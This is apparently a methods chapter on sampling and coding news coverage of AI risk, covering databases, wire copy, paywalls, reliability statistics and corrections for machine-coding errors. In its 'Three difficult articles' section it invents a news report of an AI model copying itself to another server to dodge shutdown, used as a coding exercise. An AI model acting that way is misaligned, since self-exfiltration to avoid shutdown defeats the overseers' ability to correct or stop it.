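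It is safer to use search terms that name the technology and none that name a danger. The researcher can then read a few hundred random results to see how many are really about AI. To find stories the search missed, such as one about a welfare algorithm, someone has to go through everything a few outlets published in a sample week and pick out the AI stories by hand. This second check is tedious, and researchers often skip it.

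Many articles that match a search are barely about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues retrieved 15,539 and discarded 4,525 because the search term appeared on the web page but not in the article itself. Researchers also need a rule for choosing among the remaining articles. Requiring AI in the headline or first paragraph favours product launches, company news and warnings of catastrophe, which are mainly about AI. It excludes a report on a bank's results that mentions in the sixth paragraph that software will replace 2,000 clerks. Accepting any mention keeps that report, but also hundreds of articles that say too little about AI to frame it. Coders can instead mark AI as the main subject, a secondary subject or a passing mention, and the researcher can then publish results with and without the secondary group.

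### Press releases and wire copy

Companies write press releases to promote themselves, and some databases file them alongside news. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched American sources in LexisNexis from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of talking about AI. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, had the most matches. PR Newswire and two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 301 of the 670 uses of the "economic gold rush" frame, in which AI brings enormous wealth. They supplied only 36 of the 480 uses of the "killer robots" frame, in which autonomous weapons threaten humanity.

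The "gold rush" frame was well ahead of "killer robots" when press releases were counted, but it falls behind, 369 to 444, when they are excluded. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that threat frames came first and that opportunity frames gained ground later, as AI became a business. Part of that shift may have occurred in corporate publicity rather than journalism.

Wire copy is harder to deal with because it is real news. If 50 newspapers print the same Associated Press article, one reporter and an editor chose the frame, but each newspaper chose to publish it. Suppose the article has a catastrophic frame, and the 50 papers also publish 150 staff-written articles in total, 15 of which have that frame. Counting every copy gives 65 out of 200, or 32.5 percent. Counting the wire story once gives 16 out of 151, or 10.6 percent.

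Whether to count the wire story once or 50 times depends on the study's question. A study of how reporters' backgrounds affect their frames should count it once. A study of what outlets present to readers should count all 50 copies, but give them a shared label so that the analysis doesn't treat them as 50 separate pieces of writing. Headlines should be analyzed separately, since papers often write their own for the same wire text.

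The choice of database can affect which articles are counted. Pacific Standard's *The Blind Spot of Search Engines* describes work by the political scientists David Weaver and Bruce Bimber, who found that LexisNexis left out wire stories that individual newspapers ran. They compared it with Google News for stories on nanotechnology in 2006 and 2007, and LexisNexis had missed more than half of those in major papers. Databases have changed since then, but a sample that leaves out wire stories makes newspapers look more different from one another than they were to their readers.

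A smaller problem is that deleting duplicates automatically can credit a frame to the wrong outlet. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 complete or near-complete copies, some of which existed only because their searches overlapped. Their 18 sites included MSN, which has no news editors of its own. When a program finds the same article on MSN and on the site that produced it, the researcher has to specify which copy to keep.

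### How 921,057 addresses became 12,385 articles

Allaham and colleagues report their losses at each stage, which many researchers don't.

| Stage | Items left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses from GDELT matching the 40 terms | 921,057 | |
| On Media Cloud's list of English-language news sites | 178,172 | 19.3% |
| Text successfully retrieved | 31,252 | 17.5% |
| Reports some impact of AI | 20,935 | 67.0% |
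| Reports a negative impact | 12,385 | 59.2% |

The first cut was meant to remove aggregators and press-release sites. It removed four-fifths of the addresses, including any news sites missing from Media Cloud's list. In the second cut, the team's software failed to retrieve almost five articles for every one it retrieved, because the page had disappeared or a paywall or sign-up form blocked it. This cut is more worrying because the failures were almost certainly not spread evenly. If they had been, the remaining 31,252 articles would be plenty. The published tables count only these remaining articles, so a reader cannot work out how many each outlet lost.

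A language model, GPT-4o, made the last two cuts. Before using it, the team read 300 random articles and found an impact of AI in 77 percent of them. The model found one in 67 percent of the full set. The ten-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling chance, so the model probably discarded about 3,000 articles that the human readers would have kept.

### What paywalls remove

Despite paywalls, the sample includes some articles from subscription papers, with 503 from *The Washington Post*, 366 from *The New York Times* and 191 from *The Times* of London. *Forbes* comes first with 836, while *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* are not among the outlets that supplied most of the articles. Losing some of a paper's articles may distort the picture more than losing all of them, because a reader who sees *The New York Times* on the list will assume that its coverage is properly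 represented.

Missing subscriber-only articles can reverse the result of a comparison between funding models. In a hypothetical example, a subscription paper publishes 100 short news items about AI, 10 of them with a labor frame, and 100 long features, 40 of them with a labor frame, so the true share is 25 percent. A free site funded by advertising publishes 200 articles, 20 percent of them with a labor frame. The researcher's software collects everything from the free site, but from the subscription paper it collects 90 news items and only 10 features, because the paper keeps its features for subscribers. If the frame is as common in the collected articles of each type as in the rest, it appears in 9 of the paper's news items and 4 of its features. That is 13 percent of the paper's sample, so the paper appears to use the labor frame less than the free site does.

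Nobody knows whether real paywalls distort the results in this direction, since newspapers differ in what they let people read for free. Researchers can avoid the problem by taking paywalled outlets from a library database that holds their full text. But articles from paywalled and free outlets then come through different channels, with different rules on wire copy. Collecting at least one outlet through both channels would show how much difference the channel makes. Databases may also require a separate licence for processing articles by machine, as Factiva, Nexis Uni and ProQuest all did under the 2020 terms that Karstens and colleagues compared.

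Web archives are another source of articles, but they are losing access to some publishers. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and USA Today Co. have also started blocking the archive because they fear AI companies will scrape it for training data. Studies of how a publisher's relations with AI companies affect its coverage may therefore lose the publishers most wary of those companies. Archives are incomplete even without such blocking. Klimin tried to fill the gap in GDELT from two archives, aiming to recover about 30 percent of the missing volume, but recovered only about 14 percent.

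### The choice of denominator

If a frame appears in 20 percent of the 12,385 articles reporting harm (2,477 articles) and in no others, it appears in about 8 percent of the 31,252 articles retrieved. Both percentages are correct, but they would give readers very different impressions of how common the frame is.

The choice of which articles to count can reverse a comparison between outlets. Imagine two outlets that each publish 1,000 articles on AI. The first reports harm in 100 articles and uses the catastrophic frame in 20 of those. The second reports harm in 400 and uses the catastrophic frame in 60 of those. The first outlet uses the frame in a larger share of its harm articles (20 percent, against 15 percent for the second), but a smaller share of all its AI articles (2 percent, against 6 percent). Allaham and colleagues calculate their percentages from harm articles, so they can compare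 which dangers dominate each country's coverage of harm, but not how much its readers hear about any danger. The OECD counts all AI news, and finds that the share reporting harm has fallen slightly.

Articles can also be counted as a share of all news, which is an even wider base. Imbrie and colleagues found at least one of their four frames in 3,207 articles, which is 2.6 percent of the 125,567 that mentioned AI and about 0.04 percent of the 7.9 million they searched. Media Cloud can show matching stories as a percentage of everything the chosen outlets published on a given day. This percentage is useful for tracking trends because Media Cloud's archive has been taking in fewer stories since 2022, for reasons its team has not established, and a raw count would fall as a result.

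Denominators can also contain small errors. Allaham and colleagues report 7,893 American articles in their text but 7,983 in their tables. Only the second figure is consistent with the six-country total of 12,385.

### Headlines, opinion and missing media

Media Cloud exports titles but not text, so a headline study takes far less work than a full-text one. Editors usually write the headlines, which makes them good for studying what an outlet wants to emphasise but poor for studying reporters. Headlines also rarely have room for a cause and a remedy as well as a problem. *MediaGraph* (2026), a study of Indian reporting on farmers' protests, compromised by using the title and the first 100 words, on the grounds that news stories put the essentials first. This rule works best for hard news, because many features and columns put the essentials later, for example by opening with a scene and reaching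 the argument halfway down. Where full text is available, coding the headline and the body separately takes little extra work and shows how often their framing differs.

Opinion pieces also need their own label, because a guest columnist chooses the frame and the outlet chooses only whether to print it. Mixing opinion with news can also create what looks like a political difference. In the American part of Allaham and colleagues' sample, just over half of the articles from outlets rated as right-biased came from *Hot Air*, a commentary site, and NewsBusters, which criticises other media. A large share of the left-of-centre articles came from *Business Insider*, *The Washington Post* and CNBC, which employ large reporting staffs. Some of the difference between right and left in these data may therefore be a difference between commentary and reporting.

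Most samples contain only written articles from websites and newspapers. Television coverage has to be collected separately, and the results are not directly comparable. The GDELT Project publishes word and phrase counts from television captions in ten-minute blocks, but not the captions themselves. The counts show how often a channel broadcast the word "extinction", but not who said it or whom they blamed. Library databases hold some transcripts and a few podcasts. Most newsletters are in none of these collections, so a reporter who leaves a newspaper to start one usually drops out of the data. A web-only sample of September 2026 coverage would miss the evening bulletins that critics complained about most.

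### A checklist for judging a sample

Karstens and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their sources, exact search terms and dates of access. A reader who has those can ask:

- Why these outlets, and does one of them supply most of the articles in its group?
- Which product did the researchers search? "LexisNexis" can mean several, with different contents.
- Do any of the search terms name a danger, and did anyone check what the search missed?
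- How prominent did AI have to be in an article?
- What happened to press releases, and does a wire story count once or once per outlet?
- How many articles did each outlet lose at each stage, especially to paywalls?
- Is each percentage a share of harm articles, AI articles or all news?
- Did the coders read headlines, openings or full text, and did they separate news from opinion?

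## Coding frames by hand so that coders agree

Once the sample is fixed, coders read the articles and record which frames each one contains, following a codebook of written definitions and rules. If two coders using the same codebook often reach different answers, an apparent difference between outlets may only reflect who coded the articles.

Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015) stress in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* that a reliability check mainly tests the codebook, since another team should be able to apply the same rules and get the same codes. Reliable codes may still be invalid, meaning that they don't measure what the study claims to measure. For example, two coders who mark the catastrophic frame wherever they see the word "robot" will agree perfectly, even though the word doesn't show that an article presents AI as a catastrophe.

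### Whole frames or separate elements

The simplest method is to read an article and judge directly whether it contains, say, the catastrophic frame. Matthes and Kohring (2008), in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames*, see two dangers in this. Researchers often fail to explain where their list of frames came from, so they may be finding "researcher frames, not media frames". Coders who have learned the list also tend to fit articles to it and overlook new frames.

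In the method Matthes and Kohring prefer, coders answer narrower questions based on Entman's four elements: what the article is about, who is responsible for the risks and benefits, what those risks and benefits are, and how the article judges the technology. A cluster analysis then groups articles with similar answers, and the researchers interpret each group as a frame. The coders do not know which frame they are coding, so their expectations have less influence on the coding.

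Matthes and Kohring tried this on 1,000 *New York Times* articles about biotechnology, 100 for each year from 1992 to 2001. They found three clusters in the first five years and six in the next five. One of the new clusters, on genetically modified crops and food, was the only negative one in the decade. A list of whole frames written in 1996 would probably not have included it.

It is plausible that coders agree more easily on elements than on whole frames, but this study did not test this by having coders judge whole frames in the same articles. The evidence on reliability is also thin. Two coders reached an average agreement of 0.80 on ten American articles. In a check with coders from 12 countries, on only two articles, agreement ranged from 0.68 for negative judgements to 0.82 for types of risk. These figures measure agreement on the separate answers and do not show that a second coder's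 answers would have produced the same clusters.

The clusters are arguably partly topics rather than frames. In the crops and food cluster, 92 percent of the articles were about agriculture or food. The largest cluster after 1996 held a quarter of the articles. These articles blamed or credited almost nobody and made hardly any moral judgements, so the cluster is barely a frame by Entman's definition. The analysis also put each article in a single cluster, although Matthes and Kohring accept that an article can contain several frames.

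Rare frames are a bigger problem for a study of AI risk. Matthes and Kohring left out any answer that appeared in 5 percent of articles or fewer, because rare answers do little to form clusters. This makes statistical sense, but if few articles mention extinction, the catastrophic frame could be missing from the results.

The one real advantage of whole-frame coding is that a reader can pick up irony or an implied threat that no single question covers. Matthes and Kohring reply that researchers should name and code any further ingredient of a frame, because otherwise they cannot measure it. This is a good rule for writing a codebook under any method.

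A study of four known frames can combine the two methods by asking coders about each element and then assembling the answers with a fixed rule. One workable rule counts a frame as present if the article presents the danger as coming from AI and includes at least one of the following: an explanation of why it would happen or who is to blame, a moral judgement, or a remedy. Under this rule, the IANS report on Uber has no labor frame because it presents the job cuts as a remedy, not as the danger. Researchers can still run a cluster analysis on articles about other risks to look for unexpected frames.

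### Presence, dominance and headlines

Coders should record separately whether a frame is present, whether it dominates the article, and whether it appears in the headline, because these measures can produce very different counts. When Chuan and colleagues coded topics, business and the economy was the main topic of 143 of their 399 articles but came up in 264.

Presence is the better measure of whether readers encounter a danger at all. Dominance shows what a story is mostly about, but only one frame can dominate an article, so when one frame's share of articles rises, the others' share falls even if journalists write about them as often as before. Coders also need the option of saying that no frame dominates. Otherwise they will have to choose one even when an article gives several frames equal space, and different coders will choose different frames.

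Graves-Sandriman lists headlines, images, placement and quotations among the technical devices of framing, as opposed to rhetorical devices such as metaphor. Coders should judge the headline before they read the article, so that the article does not influence their judgment. To be coded for a frame, a headline needs only to name the danger and connect it to AI. By this looser test, the IANS headline about job cuts in an "AI shift" has a labor frame, although the article does not.

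### From codebook to final codes

Each entry in the codebook should have a definition, examples that count, examples that do not, and a few borderline cases with the decision and the reason for it. The general rules need as much care:

- A quoted person's warning counts as well as the journalist's own, and the coder records who gave it.
- If an article raises a danger only to dismiss it, the coder marks the frame "rejected", which is different from both present and absent.
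- If an article names a danger without developing it, the coder marks "mention only".
- Coders describe any other risk in a few words of their own.

Zai and colleagues give a good example of how to train coders. After a first training session, their 11 coders coded some test articles. A second session dealt with what had confused them, and the team adjusted the codebook. After a second test showed no remaining problems, the coders did a third test, and the published reliability figures come only from that one. Fresh articles are important in the final test because coders who have just discussed an article will agree about it whether or not the codebook is clear.

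After the final test, coders can divide up most of the articles, but two coders should still code each article in a random subset. Lacy and colleagues also advise checking each coder against their own earlier work when coding takes a long time, since people's standards drift. A simple way is to give coders some articles they have already coded, mixed in with the new ones.

The researcher should assign articles to coders at random and hide the outlet's name where possible. Suppose one coder sees a labor frame in 30 percent of any set of articles and another sees it in 20 percent of the same set. If the first codes every article from *The Guardian* and the second codes every article from Fox News, the outlets will appear to differ by 10 percentage points even if their coverage is identical.

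Researchers have to measure disagreements between coders before settling them. The two coders can then discuss each case, or a third can decide without seeing the earlier codes. Discussion catches careless mistakes, but the junior coder may simply defer to the senior one. Using a third coder avoids this but takes more work. Fast and Horvitz found that the rule for combining codes can change the results, so researchers should choose it in advance and keep the original codes.

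Graves-Sandriman worked alone to identify the frames in her study. One careful reader can discover frames, but one reader's count is no evidence that anyone else would get the same number.

### Krippendorff's alpha and rare frames

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of articles on which two coders agree. Its weakness is that coders can agree often by chance, especially about something rare. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general formula:

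alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

When two coders apply a yes-or-no code, observed disagreement is the share of articles they code differently. Expected disagreement is the probability that two codes drawn at random from both coders' pooled codes would differ. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance.

Suppose two coders look for the catastrophic frame in 200 articles. Both see it in 6, neither sees it in 184, and they differ on 10. They agree on 95 percent of the articles, so observed disagreement is 0.05. The pool holds 400 codes: 22 yes (two for each of the 6 articles, plus one for each of the 10) and 378 no. The chance of drawing one of each is

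2 × 22 × 378 ÷ (400 × 399) = 0.104

and alpha is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.104, or about 0.52.

Now suppose the two coders look for a common frame in another 200 articles. Both see it in 90, neither sees it in 100, and they again differ on 10. Their pooled codes are 190 yes and 210 no, so the expected disagreement is 0.50.

| | Rare frame | Common frame |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders see it | 6 | 90 |
| Neither sees it | 184 | 100 |
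| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Alpha | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The low alpha reflects a real problem, because the coders agreed on only 6 of the 16 articles in which at least one of them saw the rare frame. Nearly all their agreement was on articles in which no coder saw it. An outlet's count of articles with the catastrophic frame could more than double depending on which of the 10 disputed articles the researcher accepts.

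Lacy and colleagues report Krippendorff's advice to rely on codes with an alpha above 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. By that standard, an alpha of 0.52 is too low to use. They also note that no research has established the right minimum, and that a team should make its codebook as reliable as it can instead of stopping at a threshold. Judging whether an article is for or against something is harder than naming its topic, but they reject this as a reason for lower standards because they have exceeded 0.80 on such judgements themselves.

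Some researchers think alpha is too harsh on rare categories. Zai and colleagues used Brennan and Prediger's kappa instead, partly because it suits unlikely categories better. It assumes that coders who guess would choose every category equally often. For a yes-or-no code with 95 percent agreement, it gives 0.90 however rare the frame is. This credits coders for correctly ruling a frame out, which is part of their job. But it would give both tests in the table the same high score, so it is little use to someone who wants to count the rare frame. If researchers publish the four underlying counts, readers can calculate whichever coefficient they trust.

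A random test set may contain too few examples of a rare frame to show whether coders agree on it. If 5 percent of articles have the frame, the 40 articles that Chuan and colleagues used for their reliability test would include about 2, and the 110 that Zai and colleagues used would include 5 or 6. Researchers can fix this by oversampling, which means adding articles that are likely to contain the frame. Searching for "extinction" will mostly find obvious cases, so the added articles should include some that a first reader found difficult. They should be mixed with ordinary articles so that coders cannot guess why an article is there.

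Oversampling also raises alpha without any improvement in the coders. Two coders might each spot the frame in 90 percent of the articles that have it, wrongly see it in 2 percent of those that don't, and make their mistakes independently. If 4 percent of the test articles have the frame, alpha will be about 0.57. If half do, the same coders will score about 0.78, although their raw agreement falls from roughly 96 to 89 percent. The score on the oversampled set shows how well coders can recognise the frame, while the score on a random set shows how far to trust their codes in the actual study, where most articles lack the frame and false alarms make up a larger share of the articles they code as having it. A study needs to report both scores, and must either leave the extra articles out of its estimate of how common the frame is or weight them down.

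Researchers should also report alpha for each frame. Chuan and colleagues give a single average of 0.8 for all their codes, and Zai and colleagues give a single 0.70 for all their frames. If three frames had alphas of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88 and the catastrophic frame had 0.52, the average would be 0.80, and a reader could not tell from it that the catastrophic counts were unusable.

### Why the MIT risk domains do not fit

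*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the best-known existing list of risks, is a useful catalogue but a poor substitute for new codes, because its domains cut across the four frames. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Allaham and colleagues used an earlier version for their news articles.

| Frame | Where the MIT scheme puts it | What shares those domains |
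|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | AI system safety, failures and limitations; some under malicious actors and misuse | Unreliable software, unexplained decisions, the welfare of AI systems; scams and malware |
| Bias | Discrimination and toxicity | Hate speech, pornography, violent content |
| Labor | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Data centres' energy use, concentrated power, weak regulation |
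| Misinformation | Accidental falsehoods under misinformation; deliberate disinformation under malicious actors and misuse | Filter bubbles; surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons |

The remaining two domains, privacy and security, and human-computer interaction, mostly fall outside the four frames.

Allaham and colleagues found socioeconomic and environmental harm in 37.3 percent of their American articles, but that figure doesn't show how many concerned jobs and how many concerned electricity. They found the system safety domain in 20 percent. This domain covered both complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails break easily and warnings that AI could annihilate humankind, so an outlet that often reports on faulty chatbots could look as worried about extinction as one that writes almost only about extinction.

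The subdomains help somewhat, since environmental harm has its own. Allaham and colleagues gave their language model the subdomain descriptions but published results only for the domains. Even the subdomains would leave some frames mixed, since one combines job losses with wider inequality and another combines malware with weapons of mass destruction. A researcher who uses them should record their names, because MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* numbers fraud and cyberattacks in the opposite order from the paper.

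Slattery and colleagues designed the domains to organise risks. They say that some risks belong in more than one domain, and that they have not tested whether outside users can apply the scheme reliably. A team that borrows it therefore has to run its own reliability test.

The codes below distinguish the four frames. For every article, coders record whether each frame is present and, if so, answer the question beside it.

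- **Catastrophic:** would the AI act on its own, or would people misuse it?
- **Bias:** which group does AI treat unfairly, according to the writer? (Racial discrimination and slant against conservatives need different codes here.)
- **Labor:** is the threat to jobs, to wages or to working conditions? Inequality in general is not enough.
- **Misinformation:** is the falsehood deliberate, accidental or unclear?
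- **Other risk:** privacy, environmental damage, concentrated power, crime, ordinary system failure or something else?

The question about deliberate falsehood draws on a second MIT scheme, which classifies risks by who causes them, whether they are intended and when they occur. With this question, researchers can later combine or separate misinformation and disinformation, and so compare their results with studies that used either definition. They can also use codes this detailed as the standard for checking a machine's coding.

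### Three difficult articles

The first invented article reports that an AI model in a laboratory test copied itself to another server to avoid being shut down. The first ten paragraphs describe the test and the company's weak safeguards. In the eleventh, a scientist warns that later models could permanently escape human control and calls for a halt to training. The catastrophic frame is present because the article includes both the danger and a remedy, but ordinary system failure is the dominant frame. Coders mark the headline, "AI model copied itself to dodge shutdown", as "no" for the catastrophic frame because it doesn't mention a catastrophe. Cutting the eleventh paragraph would remove the catastrophic frame from the article but leave its MIT domain unchanged.

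In the second, a political campaign uses a cloned voice to tell voters in Black neighbourhoods that their polling station has moved, and the reporter blames the company that sold the voice software without checks. The misinformation frame is present and dominant, and the falsehood is deliberate. The bias code is no, because the campaign chose the victims and the article does not present the AI as treating them differently from anyone else. Some coders will want to add the bias frame because the victims belong to one racial group. The code would be yes if the reporter had found that the software itself selected Black voters as easier to fool.

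The third is a column that calls fear of extinction a sales pitch. In the second half, the columnist describes warehouse workers whose shifts are set by software and asks for a law to limit the practice. A search for "extinction" would find the column, and a hurried coder might mark the catastrophic frame as present, but the correct code is "rejected". The labor frame is present because the column describes harm to working conditions and proposes a remedy. It is also dominant, because the attack on extinction talk mainly serves to introduce it. Another coder could reasonably say that the two halves carry equal weight and that no frame dominates. If coders keep disagreeing about columns like this one, the codebook needs a firmer rule, such as marking as dominant the frame for whichever danger the writer wants people to act on.

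## Coding frames by machine and correcting its errors

Hand coding is slow. Zai and colleagues needed 11 coders for 2,594 articles, and Allaham and colleagues collected 12 times as many. A program can code that many in hours and applies the same rule to every article. It also repeats the same mistakes, so coding more articles does not reduce the error.

### What each method mistakes for a frame

Word lists are the simplest method. The researcher lists words for each danger, and a program marks every article that contains one of them. Anyone can inspect the list and repeat the count. But the program detects only mentions, so it also marks articles that dismiss a danger or name it without framing AI around it.

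Topic models need no list, because they find groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles. Zai and colleagues used a version that also accounts for whether the wording is positive, negative or neutral. They set it to find 100 topics, and two of them matched each topic to a frame by reading its 15 most representative words. For example, they assigned a topic with the words "firm", "investor", "boom", "venture" and "nvidia" to economic optimism. But a topic may be just a subject and not a frame, a criticism that Ryazanov and colleagues make of Nguyen and Hekman's clusters, such as "AI & Healthcare". The two readers in Zai's team agreed well (a kappa of 0.83), but this shows only that they interpreted the word lists alike, not that the articles contain the frames.

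A trained classifier learns which features go with each code in articles that people have already coded, then uses those features to code the rest. Some of them may be accidental. If most of the catastrophic articles in the training set quote Geoffrey Hinton, the classifier may treat his name as a sign of the frame and miss warnings from anyone else. The parser that Ryazanov and colleagues used is also a trained system, though it labels semantic frames. They gave it only sentences that mention AI by name, which leaves out sentences that refer to AI only as "it". Any method that reads single sentences would miss a frame in Entman's sense when the problem is in one paragraph and the remedy in another.

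A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can code articles without any training examples. The researcher writes instructions, called a prompt, and the model returns a label. It can read a whole article and apply a rule such as "mark the frame as rejected if the writer dismisses the danger". But it may rely on the ordinary meaning of a label instead of the codebook's definition, and it usually returns a plausible answer even when the definition is wrong.

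The prompt that Allaham and colleagues print for their last coding step contains such a mistake. They describe using the MIT subdomains, but the prompt lists 32 other categories, including "existential_threats". That category's definition covers unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency, and nearly repeats the definition of "ethical_impact" just above it. Someone probably pasted the wrong text. GPT-4o may have followed the label and coded warnings of extinction correctly, or followed the definition and put them elsewhere. At least some ended up under system safety, where the team quotes one, but the published totals do not show how many were misclassified.

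### Hand and machine coding of the same debate

Zai and colleagues coded the same debate by hand and by machine, so their study shows how much the choice of method can change the findings. The two methods produced broadly similar rankings, with the progress frame first (35.5 percent by hand, 29.6 percent by machine) and ethics and morality last of the six frames. They differed more on scientific and technical uncertainty (16 percent by hand, 8.3 percent by machine).

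The percentages measure slightly different things. The hand figures are each frame's share of all the frames that coders recorded, while the machine figures estimate how much of an average article each frame takes up. Totals can also be similar when the methods disagree about individual articles. For example, two methods could each find the ethics frame in 100 articles, with no article in both sets.

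The human coders and the topic model disagreed most sharply over whether coverage favoured AI. Within the progress and economic frames, the coders found mostly favourable positions and the model found mostly unfavourable ones. A researcher with only the machine results would have concluded that the press was hostile. Zai and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's use of the sentiment of word combinations without their context. This is plausible, since an article that favours AI can still contain many negative words.

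Hand and machine coding also gave different results for who was speaking. Journalists made up 62.6 percent of the voices by hand and 14.6 percent by machine, while politicians made up 3.2 percent by hand and 32.8 percent by machine. The software looked for named people and organisations, and reporters seldom name themselves in their own articles. It also counted people whom an article mentioned but did not quote. The paper reports the difference between the methods as not significant (p = 0.22), which must be an error, because the chi-square value beside it (56.2 with 7 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value far below 0.001.

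Some associations changed direction between hand and machine coding, which is the most worrying result for a study of predictors. The uncertainty frame was more likely in articles where business figures spoke when humans did the coding, but less likely when a machine did. Part of the reason is that the human coders recorded speakers only when they voiced a frame, a rule that itself tends to make speakers and frames appear together in the hand-coded data.

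### What an F1 of 0.90 leaves open

Researchers usually test a machine by comparing its codes with human ones. Three measures are useful here:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of articles with the frame that the machine marks.
- **Specificity** is the share of articles without the frame that the machine leaves unmarked.
- **Precision** is the share of marked articles that really have the frame.

The F1 score combines sensitivity and precision:

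F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

It is 1 for a perfect machine, and it gives no credit for the easy articles that everyone leaves unmarked.

Allaham and colleagues labelled 300 randomly selected negative impacts by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. F1 averaged 0.90 across the seven MIT domains, ranging from 0.76 for human-computer interaction to 1.00 for system safety.

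These are good scores, but a test of 300 impacts is too small to show much about rare categories. The full set contained 36,793 impacts, and human-computer interaction came up in 1,150 articles. If most of those articles had only one such impact, a random 300 would include about nine. Suppose there were ten, and GPT-4o found eight and wrongly added three others. Its F1 would be 0.76. If it had found nine and wrongly added two, its F1 would be 0.86. Finding eight out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The perfect score for system safety is also little help to someone studying the catastrophic frame, because that domain includes faulty chatbots too.

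The test is even less informative about each type of outlet. Judging by their share of all the impacts, Israeli outlets would have supplied about six of the 300, South African ones about five, and outlets rated as right-biased roughly 11. These samples are too small to show whether GPT-4o codes *NewsBusters* as accurately as *The Washington Post*, yet the study's main findings are comparisons between countries and between political leanings.

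The 300 items were also one-sentence summaries that GPT-4o had written. The team checked its summaries of 50 articles and was satisfied with 48. But the 0.90 applies only to the final step, so it doesn't reflect harms that the model missed when summarising or articles that it wrongly discarded before that.

### How coding errors change a percentage

Suppose that 5 percent of 10,000 articles use the catastrophic frame, and that a machine detects it with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The machine correctly marks 400 of the 500 articles that use the frame and wrongly marks 475 of the 9,500 that do not. It therefore marks 875 articles, or 8.75 percent, when the true figure is 5 percent. More than half of the marked articles are false alarms, even though the machine classifies about 94 percent of all articles correctly.

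If the researcher knows the two error rates, a formula can undo the damage. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 ÷ 0.75 = 0.05, the correct 5 percent.

When a frame is rare, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the researcher had estimated specificity at 0.93, the formula would give 2.4 percent, and at 0.97 it would give 7.5 percent. A random test set of 300 articles would include about 285 without the frame, enough to estimate specificity only to within about 2.5 percentage points.

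Error rates that are the same at every outlet shrink real differences but do not create false ones. With the error rates above, a true gap of 10 points between two outlets would appear as 7.5. Error rates that differ between outlets are more dangerous because they can create false differences. In the next example, Outlet B reviews many films about killer robots, and the machine often miscodes the plots as warnings.

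| | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| True share with the catastrophic frame | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Share the machine marks | 8.75% | 13.5% |
| Corrected with the average specificity (0.925) | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Corrected with each outlet's own specificity | 5% | 5% |

Machine coding creates a false gap of almost 5 points between two outlets that use the frame equally often. Correcting both with the same average error rate widens the gap to 6.6 points. Only correcting each outlet with its own error rate removes it, so the researcher needs enough hand-coded articles to estimate that rate for each outlet, or at least for each group the study compares.

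### Combining a hand-coded sample with machine labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects the machine's total without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The researcher hand-codes a random sample, subtracts the human share from the machine's share in that sample, and then subtracts this difference from the machine's share in the remaining articles. Suppose that in a random 400 of the 10,000 articles, the machine marks 35 and the human coders mark 20. The machine's share is then too high by 15 articles in 400, or 3.75 percentage points. If the machine also marks 8.75 percent of the remaining articles, the corrected share is 8.75 − 3.75 = 5 percent.

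Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula. They also discuss a tuned version, which gives the machine's labels less weight when they are poor. Their formulas give the following 95 percent margins of error for the example.

| Method, with 400 hand-coded articles | Estimate of the true 5% |
|---|---|
| Hand codes alone | ± 2.1 points |
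| Rogan–Gladen formula | ± 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 2.4 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ± 1.8 points |

In this case the 9,600 machine-coded articles add very little. Without tuning, they make the estimate less precise than one based on the 400 hand codes alone, because the machine's false alarms add more noise than information. If its specificity were 0.99, the untuned margin would fall to about 1.4 points. For a rare frame, eliminating false alarms before coding the full set is therefore worth a lot of effort.

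Design-based supervised learning goes further, because it corrects regressions as well as simple percentages. A researcher can therefore use it to test whether an outlet's country or politics predicts a frame. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It has four steps:

1. Choose articles for hand coding at random, and record the chance that each article had of selection.
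2. Train a model on the hand-coded articles to predict the human code from the machine's label and other facts, such as the outlet. Do this in batches, so that no article helps to train the model that predicts its own code.
3. Give every article its predicted value. If it has a human code, add the human code minus the prediction, divided by the chance of selection.
4. Run the regression on these corrected values.

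Suppose an article had a 4 percent chance of selection, the model predicts 0.4, and the human coder marks the frame as present (1). The article's corrected value is 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 0.04 = 15.4. The value is this large because the article also represents 24 others that nobody read, so it is meaningless as a code for that article alone. Across the whole set, the corrections cancel the model's bias, even when the bias differs between outlets.

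In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, machine labels were 90 percent accurate, but 95 percent confidence intervals from a regression on the raw labels contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. They also tested their correction method on 500 real texts about misinformation. A language model's raw labels gave estimates of the target category's share that were off by 9 percentage points on average. With 100 hand codes, the method removed almost all of this bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand codes alone.

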